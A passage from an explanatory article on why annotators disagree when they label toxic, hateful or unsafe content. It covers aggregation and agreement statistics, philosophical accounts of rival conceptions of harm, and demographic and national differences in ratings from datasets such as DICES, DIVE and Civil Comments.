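# Annotator Disagreement about Harmful Content as Evidence of Rival Conceptions of Harm

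## How harmful content is labelled, and what a conception of harm is

Annotator disagreement about harmful content occurs when people give different labels to the same text, image or chatbot reply. Companies and researchers pay these people, called annotators or raters, to label items as toxic, offensive, hateful or unsafe. They use the labels to train and test software that filters comment sections, cleans training text for language models, and grades the models' replies. This software usually works with one label per item, but annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement is noise, caused by things like fatigue or a misplaced click. Some is systematic, meaning that it recurs in a pattern tied to who the annotators are or what they believe. Systematic disagreement may be evidence that people hold rival conceptions of harm, that is, different standards for what counts as harm. The strength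 of that evidence depends on where the labels come from and on what counts as a difference in standards rather than in something else.

### One comment, four raters

Suppose a local newspaper reports on plans for a Pride march, and a reader comments, "You people always need a parade for something." The comment contains no slur or threat. It could be contempt for gay people, a grumble from someone who lives on the route, or a gay reader's joke with friends.

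The parade comment could be labelled in the same way as those in Civil Comments, a public archive of reader comments from news sites. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), raters saw each comment alone, without the one it replied to, and chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Two thirds of the comments had four raters. A comment counts as toxic when at least half of its raters pick one of the two toxic answers. So if two raters call the parade comment toxic, one finds it hard to say and one sees nothing wrong, it gets the same label as a comment that all four found very toxic.

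Reducing several labels to one in this way is called aggregation, and is usually done by majority vote or, for ratings on a scale, by averaging. (The rule just described is slightly looser than a majority, since a tie is enough.) Four raters are also a small sample. If 40 per cent of all possible raters would call the comment toxic, a random panel of four has about a 52 per cent chance of including at least two of them, and so of giving the comment a label that most raters would not. Some datasets are disaggregated, meaning they keep each annotator's label. Perspectivism, the approach that treats differing labels as information to keep, depends on these datasets.

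*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) warns that averaging labels makes it easy to confuse statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If that annotator knows the community under discussion better than the others do, the average may instead reflect the others' prejudice.

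A developer next trains a classifier on many thousands of texts and their single labels, which no longer show that two raters did not call the parade comment toxic. The classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 to comments that nobody has rated, and a moderator or researcher picks the score above which a comment counts as toxic. The best-known tool of this kind is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will keep running until December 31, 2026. Large language models are replacing it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the score corresponds neither to annotator agreement nor to severity, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that six people in ten would object.

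### What the labels ask for

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for raters do not match this definition. The definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, but the instructions allow raters to apply the label for either. The mismatch extends beyond Perspective, because the Civil Comments raters worked from the same published guidelines, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). One rater may therefore ask whether the parade comment is rude while another asks whether anyone would leave because of it, and they can give opposite labels without disagreeing about anything.

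"Hateful" is narrower. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for OpenAI's moderation classifier, which define hateful content as abuse that targets a group, or its members, because of their group identity. The rules exempt neutral mentions of a group and hate speech that someone quotes in order to comment on it. Under these rules, whether the parade comment is hateful depends largely on whom "you people" refers to, which a rater who cannot see the thread has to guess. "Unsafe", a common word for bad chatbot replies, covers several kinds of content. The OpenAI rules, which use the word "undesired", cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Harassment there includes material that someone might use merely to annoy a real person. For "offensive", raters judge whether a text gives offence,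 which is arguably a different matter from harm. Few of these labels require raters to judge directly whether anybody would be worse off.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement, the share of items on which two raters match, misleads when the label is rare. Artstein gives the example of two annotators who each mark 1 per cent of the words in a text and never mark the same word. They still agree on 98 per cent of the text. Toxic comments are rare as well (7.6 per cent of the Civil Comments threads that Yue studied), so researchers prefer coefficients that subtract the agreement that chance would produce. A widely used one is Krippendorff's alpha:

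α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the raters agree no more than if chance had produced their labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, illustrates the sum with two observers, Meg and Owen, who judge ten items. If the items are comments and the two possible answers are "toxic" and "not toxic", the counts come out like this:

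| | Owen says toxic | Owen says not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Meg says toxic | 1 comment | 1 comment |
| Meg says not toxic | 3 comments | 5 comments |

Meg and Owen differ on four of the ten comments, three that only Owen flags and one that only Meg flags, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all twenty would differ. Six labels are "toxic" and fourteen are "not toxic", so that chance is 2 × (14/20) × (6/19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, which means that Meg and Owen's agreement on six of the ten comments is barely better than chance.

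Different patterns of disagreement can give the same alpha. If Meg and Owen swap labels on the one comment that only Meg flagged, there are still four mismatches and six "toxic" labels, so alpha is still 0.095. But Owen now flags everything that Meg flags and four more comments, which is the pattern a difference in threshold would produce. The two may agree entirely on what makes a comment worse and disagree only on how bad it must be to be labelled toxic. In the original table, each flags something that the other doesn't, which a difference in threshold alone cannot produce. One of them may be attending to something that the other ignores, or one of them may have made a mistake.

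Alpha also doesn't show whether disagreement comes from the raters or from their circumstances. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) sorts the reasons for disagreement about toxicity into differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness, and any of the four can lower alpha to the same value. A respectable coefficient can also hide a pattern in the disagreement. Yue compared two language models' labels with the crowd's using Cohen's kappa, a related coefficient. The model that agreed better with the crowd (0.31 against 0.26) made toxicity appear to rise as reply threads grow deeper, whereas toxicity falls slightly in the crowd's labels and in the other model's.

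### Concept and conception

The idea that people might share a word such as "harm" yet hold different standards for it comes from legal and political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating the concept of justice from conceptions of justice. People who disagree about principles can still share the concept that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between their claims. A conception is a person's set of principles for deciding which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Rawls adds that the distinction between concept and conception does not itself settle any important question.

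Ronald Dworkin illustrated the distinction between a concept and a conception with a practical example in a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books. A father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, but he does not mean only those. If a child persuades him that one of them was fair, he will say that his instruction stands and that he had misapplied it. He has appealed to the concept of fairness, whereas telling his children to settle hard cases by Bentham's utilitarianism would have laid down a particular conception of it. On this account, members of a group share a concept when they agree on a good number of standard cases and test doubtful ones against them. They hold different conceptions when they have different theories of why the standard cases are wrong.

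Harm fits the scheme well enough. Nearly everyone would count a credible death threat as harmful, but one person might think so because it frightens and endangers its target, and another because it degrades the target in public. These two people could disagree about the parade comment, which frightens nobody but may well be degrading.

Dworkin's distinction between a concept and a conception also applies to labelling instructions. "Mark the harmful comments" appeals to the concept of harm and leaves each annotator to work out a conception, whereas the OpenAI rules specify one. Markov and colleagues held that imprecise instructions make annotators rely on their own judgement, and they met regularly to discuss borderline cases, added examples to the rules and audited the results. Annotators who agree after this process have learned OpenAI's conception, so their labels reveal little about their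 own, and error is the first explanation to consider for any remaining disagreement. Evidence of rival conceptions therefore has to come mostly from loose instructions, which are also the easiest to misunderstand. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, sought a middle way when they compared rater groups in the United States. Candidates had to answer at least 75 per cent of the screening questions correctly and saw an explanation for each wrong answer, but the researchers kept ambiguous examples about the groups under study out of the test to avoid dictating the answers they wanted to observe.

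Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, made the stronger claim that disputes over the proper use of some concepts never end, although every side has respectable arguments. His invented example is a bowling championship without points or judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and each team's supporters call it the true champion because they think it plays the game best. Gallie sets seven conditions for such a concept. The concept must apply to (I) a valued achievement that is (II) internally complex, (III) open to rival descriptions that rank its parts differently, and (IV) liable to change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party must (V) know that others contest its use and have some grasp of their criteria. The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one: (VI) all parties derive their use from an exemplar whose authority they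 accept, and (VII) their competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Harm easily meets the second, third and fourth conditions, since fear, injury, humiliation and exclusion are all parts of it and people rank them differently. It fits the first condition, that the concept be appraisive, less well, because Gallie's own examples (art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life) are all things people aspire to, and harm is not. One can stretch "appraisive" to include condemnation, but then the exemplar must be dropped or replaced with something like Dworkin's standard cases. For annotation, the main obstacle is the fifth condition, that people know others contest their use of the concept, because a rater working alone need not suspect that anyone would answer differently. Split labels could therefore show that people apply different criteria, but not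 that they contest the concept in Gallie's sense. Gallie's worry about confusion also applies directly to "toxic", if some raters use the word for rudeness and others for whatever drives readers away.

### Different standards or different facts

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, disagree about the parade comment. Ana marks it harmful and Ben does not. They might expect the same effects, that some gay readers will feel slighted and nobody will leave, but apply different standards. Ana counts the slight as a harm, while Ben counts only being driven out of the conversation. Or they might both hold that a comment is harmful if it drives people out, but Ana expects gay readers to stop commenting and Ben expects them to shrug it off. Both cases produce the same labels, but they differ in how Ana and Ben would respond to evidence. A reliable count of the readers who left ought to settle the second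 disagreement but would have no bearing on the first.

The usual definition of toxicity makes the second kind of dispute likely, because raters must make a difficult prediction to apply it. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time users spent on them, the opposite of what the definition would suggest.

### The steps from split labels to rival conceptions

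Anyone who argues from split labels to rival conceptions of harm worth taking seriously has to establish five things.

1. The splits exceed what chance and carelessness produce. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent answers around 25 per cent of the time, so two raters with the same standard will often differ.
2. The splits follow groups or stable individual outlooks. Here Xu and Jurgens caution that a pattern across a group does not uniformly predict how any one member labels.
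3. The labels concern harm, and not only manners or taste.
4. The cause is a different standard of harm, as opposed to error, unclear rules or different factual beliefs. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish cases in which no right label exists because the task is underspecified from cases in which reasonable people understand the task fully and still differ. Only the latter help the argument.
5. The rival standards deserve consideration. No statistic can establish this. A group might hold, with perfect consistency, that insults to outsiders never harm anyone, and Dworkin's father, who leaves his children to work out what is fair, still assumes that they can get it wrong.

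Some would go further and define what each group counts as harmful by the outputs of a classifier trained on that group's labels, which takes two more steps.

6. The classifier captures the group's standard beyond the examples it learned from. Software can latch on to a cue that people mostly disregard. Yue found that the language model Claude Haiku flagged 12 per cent of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51 per cent of those with four or more; for a single human rater the figures were 6 and 10 per cent. A group's classifier with a fault of this kind would condemn comments that the group itself finds harmless.
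7. Several such classifiers can be combined usefully. A rule that flags whatever any one of them flags would catch the parade comment on a single group's objection, but each classifier added to the set can only increase the number of flagged comments, and it brings its own mistakes along with its group's standard.

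## Differences between demographic and cultural groups in ratings of harmful content

If people hold rival conceptions of harm, some of their disagreements over labels should correlate with group membership or stable individual outlooks. Group differences are easier to study. Researchers ask raters about their age, gender, ethnicity, sexuality or country, show everyone the same material, and compare the answers. Several large studies between 2021 and 2024 found differences between groups. Work from 2025 also found them in ratings of generated images, and between people who belong to the group a post is about and people who don't.

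A group that flags more comments than another may only have a lower threshold. If each group flags comments that the other lets through, that is better evidence that their standards differ.

### How much each group flags

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments in batches of twenty. The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and the researchers deliberately oversampled the kind that had divided raters in a pilot. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and a rating of "moderately toxic" or worse counted as a flag.

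They then estimated how much each rater trait multiplies the odds of a flag when the other traits stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rater who flags 30 per cent of comments has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The last column below converts some of the estimates into percentages, assuming the comparison group flags 30 per cent.

| Trait of the rater | Comparison group | Odds multiplied by | Share flagged, against 30% |
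|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Neither gender nor being conservative rather than liberal made a significant difference. The figures for targets and witnesses are slightly less reliable than the others, because people answered those questions just after rating a batch of unpleasant comments.

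The two largest effects were for devout raters and LGBTQ+ raters, groups that many people would expect to disagree with each other. The two groups could be objecting to different comments, or to the same comments at a lower threshold than everyone else, and an average over all comments doesn't show which. Their objections may partly overlap, because both groups were especially likely to mark comments as threatening. Devout raters were also especially likely to mark comments as profane.

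Goyal and colleagues found much smaller gaps. They compared a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of raters who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 reader comments from the Civil Comments archive. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. The table gives each pool's odds of applying a label relative to the control pool's, so 1 means no difference.

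| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

With 382,500 ratings, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. If the control pool called 30 per cent of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call about 31 per cent toxic. The screening test may have kept the pools close together, and Kumar and colleagues' raters took no comparable test. Even so, the African American pool saw more threats but fewer insults than the control pool in the same comments, which is hard to explain by a general difference in threshold.

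### Which comments each group flags

On about 12 per cent of comments, the African American pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. These gaps ran in both directions about equally often, so they nearly cancel out in the overall odds.

Goyal and colleagues print some comments that groups of raters judged in opposite or nearly opposite ways. One commenter remarked sarcastically that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter predicted that a white man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill rather than a terrorist. All the control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Four of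 the five control raters also found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while no LGBTQ rater did.

A few reversals of this kind would happen by chance. If every rater had an even chance of calling a comment toxic, two panels of five would reach unanimous and opposite verdicts about once in 512 comments, or fifty times in 25,500. That is an upper limit, because raters are less evenly divided on most comments. The subject matter suggests that chance is not the only cause, since 71 per cent of the comments with a gap of at least a point mention an identity group, against about half of those with no gap. But comments about identity may be harder to rate, in which case two panels from the same pool would also disagree about them.

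*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compares toxicity ratings from ingroup annotators, who belong to the group that a post is about, with ratings from outgroup annotators, who do not. The posts concern Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. Three ingroup and three outgroup annotators, all living in the United States, rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group it was about, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. The ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5 per cent of posts.

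Whether outgroup annotators saw more or less toxicity than ingroup annotators depended on the group a post was about. Outgroup annotators rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than ingroup annotators did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. The gaps for posts about Latino and Mexican people were small. If the parade comment followed the pattern for posts about LGBTQ+ people, annotators outside the LGBTQ+ community would on average rate it as more toxic than annotators within it.

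Two panels of three outsiders would often disagree with each other as well, so the figure of 27.5 per cent overstates how much membership matters. The direction of the differences is better evidence. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members did to posts about one group and higher ratings to posts about three others, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance alone, and the differences were statistically significant.

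This result complicates but does not contradict the earlier finding, in which LGBTQ+ raters appeared stricter. Kumar and colleagues measured how often people flag comments on any subject, whereas Suvarna and colleagues looked at posts about the annotators' own group. People may object to more of what they read online and yet object less than outsiders do to remarks about themselves. The questions also differed. An outgroup annotator who is asked how toxic a post would be *to Muslims* has to guess at other people's reactions, while a Muslim annotator can start from their own. Some of the disagreement may therefore be factual, like Ana and Ben's disagreement over whether gay readers would stop commenting.

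The posts warrant some caution because they are machine-generated statements about minorities, taken from the ToxiGen collection. For 4,302 of the 6,822 items, a language model also wrote a comment before the post and a reply after it. Adding this context reduced disagreement on posts about Asian and Black people and increased it on posts about the other six groups, so the size of the gap between insiders and outsiders depends on how much of the conversation they see.

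### Chatbot conversations with a hundred raters each

Panels of three or five people give only a rough idea of how a whole group would judge an item. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected far more ratings per item, on far fewer items. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) consists of conversations in which human testers tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the smaller of its two sets, 123 people in the United States rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of three age bands and four ethnic categories. They later removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

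Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "yes" classified the reply as unsafe. Since the policy questions cover matters such as promoting a brand, two groups can disagree about which replies are unsafe without disagreeing about which are harmful.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot reply that a majority vote of Black raters would label unsafe but a majority vote of White raters would not. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called it unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25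 White raters.

Most developers can afford only a few raters per item. The table shows, for each group, the probability that a majority of a five-person panel would choose "unsafe" if the panel were drawn at random from a large population with that group's views.

| Source of the panel | Share who say "unsafe" | Chance of a majority for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| White raters | 36% | 25% |
| All raters | 59% | 66% |
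| Black raters | 70% | 84% |

The composition of the panel matters a great deal here, but so does chance in which raters are selected. One in four all-White panels would still label the reply unsafe, and one in six all-Black panels would not. The example also doesn't prove much by itself, because a gap this wide between groups of 23 and 25 would arise by chance in roughly one comparison in fifty, and a set of 350 conversations allows many comparisons. However, the history of lynching in the United States makes chance a less convincing explanation for this conversation than for most.

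To find patterns across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues pooled both DICES sets (252 raters and 1,340 conversations) and fitted a Bayesian multilevel model. Simplified, it treats each rating as the result of an underlying score:

score = α + rater's tendency + conversation's tendency + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + error

Here α is a baseline. The next two terms allow for raters who are strict about everything and for conversations that nearly everyone finds unsafe. Each X is 1 if the rater has a given characteristic and 0 otherwise, and its β is that characteristic's effect. Two cut-offs on the score separate "safe" from "unsure" and "unsure" from "unsafe". The model is multilevel because it estimates separate terms for raters and conversations, so a hundred ratings by one strict person don't count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. It is Bayesian because each estimate is a range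 of values with probabilities attached, which is useful when a group is small.

Ethnicity alone had no clear effect once the other characteristics were held constant, but it mattered in combination with gender and with the severity of the conversation, which experts had judged separately. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation "unsafe", while South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either gender to rate one "safe". For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20 per cent for conversations that experts considered benign to 53 per cent for extreme ones. For White raters it rose by only 11 percentage points. But the estimate for Indigenous raters is uncertain because there were just ten of them, in a category that covers peoples as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. The paper is inconsistent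 about the effect of age. Its results section reports that each older age band gave fewer "safe" ratings, but its discussion describes younger raters as more likely to answer "unsafe".

Ratings also differed by professional background. Trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters, labelled all 350 conversations in the smaller set. Aroyo and colleagues report that the expert label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34 per cent of conversations, nearly always because the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". Each majority came from about a hundred raters, so small panels cannot explain the difference. A difference this large between people who apply a written policy and people who don't shows that groups with different standards need not be demographic ones.

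### Generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, took the same approach to images. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 written prompts, each paired with an image that an AI system generated from it. The pairs come from a public challenge in which people tried to make image generators produce unsafe results, and the researchers favoured pairs that trained safety raters had already disagreed about. They recruited similar numbers of people for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and 637 people remained after quality checks. People from at least 20 of the combinations rated each pair on a five-point scale for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

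The researchers express each difference as the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. When raters scored harm to themselves, the probability was 0.55 for women against men and 0.57 for Black raters against White raters. For the youngest raters against the oldest it was 0.503, which is statistically significant in a dataset this large but negligible in practice. The results for gender and age differ from those of the 2021 survey of toxic comments, where gender made no difference and younger adults flagged more comments. This may be because raters here judged images rather than text, or because they rated harm rather than toxicity. Either way, it would be rash to describe women or young people as generally more sensitive to harmful content.

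All these gaps narrowed when raters judged how others would react, to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502. Raters also gave higher scores on average for harm to others than for harm to themselves. Many evidently knew that not everybody shared their reaction. This is relevant to Gallie's condition that people know others contest their use of a concept, since a direct question can bring out such knowledge. The gaps may also have narrowed because people of all backgrounds draw on the same stereotypes when they guess what strangers would mind.

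To estimate the practical effect of these differences, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels. For each image they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether only the first average was high enough to count as unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images for which it happened in at least half of the runs. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, this was between 24 and 28 of the 450 images about bias or stereotypes, or about 6 per cent of a collection chosen for being contentious. In each of the three categories (bias, violence and sexually explicit content), women rated between 9 and 14 images unsafe that men did not, while the reverse was rare. A lower threshold among women for rating an image unsafe could by itself explain this gender difference.

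DIVE supports the earlier finding that combinations of characteristics matter. The researchers used the GRASP framework's index, calculated by dividing agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. The index was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.39 for the youngest Black raters, but no combination of age and gender alone stood out.

In DICES, experts were stricter than the crowd about chatbot replies, but with images the trained raters and two automated safety classifiers often passed pictures that the diverse pool found harmful, especially in the bias category. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that this may be because spotting a stereotype takes more cultural knowledge than spotting blood or nudity. However, they had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from the effect of background.

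### Comparisons between countries

The larger DICES set was meant for comparing countries. It has 990 conversations, each rated on 24 questions by 60 to 70 people from a pool of 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States. But Aroyo and colleagues concentrate on the smaller, all-American set, and Homan and colleagues included ethnicity, gender, age, education and phase of data collection in their models, but not country. Many of the South Asian raters in Homan and colleagues' data probably lived in India. If so, the strictness of South Asian women could reflect a difference between countries rather than ethnic groups.

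For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate English comments from two of Jigsaw's toxicity datasets. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive" (4). Five of the comments were plainly harmless and served as an attention check.

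Average scores were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (0.80 each). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, including India and North America. The regional differences remained after adjusting for age, gender and social status. Raters in India gave an average score above 1.2, higher than any region's overall average.

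*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) later described a dataset based on the same ratings, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It adds that regional majorities disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. This matches what Goyal and colleagues found within the United States. One of the most divisive comments blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes and students. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in the Indian, sub-Saharan African, Western European and Sinosphere groups did not.

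It is hard to think of a cultural theory that would group North America with the Arab countries and Western Europe with sub-Saharan Africa, but the split may be due to chance. Each comment had as few as three raters per region. If every rater in the world had an even chance of finding a comment offensive, eight regional majorities would split four against four 27 per cent of the time. The regional averages rest on tens of thousands of ratings, so they are much more reliable than the result for any single comment, but they could reflect only different thresholds for calling a comment offensive.

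Suvarna and colleagues cite some independent evidence of differences between countries. CREHate, a 2024 project by Nayeon Lee and colleagues, collected labels for English hate speech in several countries and found that the labels differed by country.

### Nationality, moral values or language

Where people live explains little of the variation in ratings. In Davani and colleagues' statistical model, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 2.9 per cent for countries and 0.7 per cent for regions. In the *D3CODE* analysis, agreement was similarly low among people from the same region (0.09 to 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and between people from different regions (0.09 to 0.11).

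National characteristics do not clearly explain the differences between countries. People in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to find the comments less offensive, but the relationship was statistically significant only when the researchers left out China. Raters in China gave unusually low scores, below 0.6 on average, and more than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, so there may have been a problem with recruitment. Countries that score higher on a standard measure of individualism tended to find the comments more offensive. These two results are hard to reconcile, because the United States is usually considered highly individualist. With only 21 countries in the sample, either relationship could disappear if a few more were added.

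Moral values are a more plausible explanation for the regional differences. After rating the comments, everyone completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of them, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), appeared to mediate the regional differences. Regions differ in how much people value Care, for example, and people who value it more rate comments as more offensive, which accounts for part of the regional gap. The mediated effects were small, averaging 0.034 of a point for Care and 0.007 for Purity, compared with a gap of 0.39 between the highest and lowest regions.

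The effect was larger among individuals. Each extra point on the Care scale, relative to the average for a person's country, was associated with offensiveness ratings 0.14 points higher. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so the ratings of two people from the same country at opposite ends of it would differ by about 0.56 points, more than the gap between the regions with the highest and lowest average ratings. A country's average Care score had no significant effect, although 21 countries may be too few to detect one.

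Moral values therefore look more useful for explaining disagreement within countries than between them. Even people with similar moral values, at least as a questionnaire measures them, can evidently disagree about which comments are offensive. When Davani and colleagues grouped the raters into six clusters by moral profile, the members of only one cluster agreed with each other significantly more than with other raters. The same was true of six of the eight regions.

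Language is the hardest factor to rule out, because every comment was in English and many raters were not native speakers. The researchers accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well, and let them choose "I do not understand this message". Raters in Oceania, North America and Western Europe chose this most often, for about 6 per cent of comments, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. A simple language barrier would produce the opposite pattern. It would also make average scores differ between Oceania (here Australia and New Zealand) and the Sinosphere, but they were the same.

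These checks catch only misunderstandings that people notice. Someone who reads English well may still miss sarcasm and take a mocking comment literally, and would then have no reason to report a problem. Several comments also require some knowledge of American politics. One of the most divisive comments addresses "trumpers" and accuses them of defending a child predator. A reader in Ghana or Vietnam could understand every word without knowing how people usually take such insults.

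Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity, rudeness and the intention to insult a person or group, and the other half relied on their own understanding. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among those who received the definition, but they remained significant. Vague wording is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these differences, although people can still interpret "strongly impolite" by local standards of politeness.

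Using English comments also limits which differences could appear. Davani and colleagues point out that such comments probably contain few insults specific to other regions, and acknowledge that their study did not analyse local divisions such as caste. Indian raters might agree with one another far more or far less about a caste slur than about an American argument over transgender athletes.

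## How much disagreement belongs to groups rather than to individuals or chance

Comparing average ratings can show that groups differ, but not how much of the disagreement between raters those differences account for. In Davani and colleagues' data from 21 countries, nationality accounted for very little of it. To find out whether this holds more widely, researchers have to separate three sources of disagreement that look alike in a table of labels: differences between groups, stable differences between individuals, and inconsistency in each person's own ratings.

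### The parts of a rating

A simple model treats a rating as a sum:

rating = comment + group + person + (group × comment) + (person × comment) + occasion

The comment term is how bad raters in general find the text. The group and person terms are how strict a group or person is in general, so a pure difference in threshold would appear there. The two products represent reactions to particular content. For example, the group product is positive if LGBTQ+ raters find the parade comment worse than expected from their general strictness. The occasion term covers whatever would change if the same person rated the same comment again, such as fatigue or a slip.

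Rival conceptions of harm should appear mainly in the interactions between groups or individuals and particular comments, which are also the hardest terms to estimate. When each person rates each comment only once, researchers cannot separate the person-by-comment interaction from chance variation on that occasion. Ana's single label for the parade comment may reflect a settled view or a misplaced click.

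### Asking the same person twice

The remedy is to show annotators some comments again later and count the changed answers. This has been rare in work on hate speech. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports no earlier project that used such checks. In 2023, Abercrombie and colleagues published a study of how time and working in a second language affect the stability of hate speech labels. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa cite this study in *Who and What?* (2026) for a source of variation that their own analysis leaves out.

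Raters' inconsistency with themselves sets a minimum level of disagreement between them. Suppose a rater changes her answer on 25 per cent of comments, the rate Xu and Jurgens cite. A colleague with the same standard and the same inconsistency is statistically no different from that rater on another day, so the two would also differ on 25 per cent of comments. If two real raters differ on 35 per cent, only the remaining ten points need another explanation.

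By the same reasoning, inconsistency limits how high Krippendorff's alpha can be. If raters flag 30 per cent of comments, the disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Two people who share a standard but contradict their own earlier answers 25 per cent of the time would then reach an alpha of 1 − 0.25/0.42, or about 0.40. These figures are rough, because people who remember their earlier answers seem more consistent than they are, and people who have changed their minds seem more careless than they are.

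### A reliable group difference that predicts almost nothing

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B rate the parade comment, and 55 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B call it toxic. If the groups did not differ, a gap this wide would arise less than once in 100,000 samples. Yet someone who guessed "toxic" for every member of A and "not toxic" for every member of B would be right only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing at random.

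Members of the same group also do not agree much more with each other than with outsiders. Two members of A disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5 per cent. A member of A and a member of B disagree with a probability of 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 per cent. Group membership accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in the labels. This small difference can still change an aggregated label, because majority votes in A and B would produce opposite labels. But it does not justify saying that members of A share a standard that members of B reject.

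The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group averages. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how far group membership helps to predict individual labels. They trained a model on labels from 5,002 raters in Kumar and colleagues' survey of toxic comments, with a separate final layer for each rater. They then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation, testing one attribute at a time. As a control, they randomly shuffled people among the groups. If group membership helped, the model should have predicted labels better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones.

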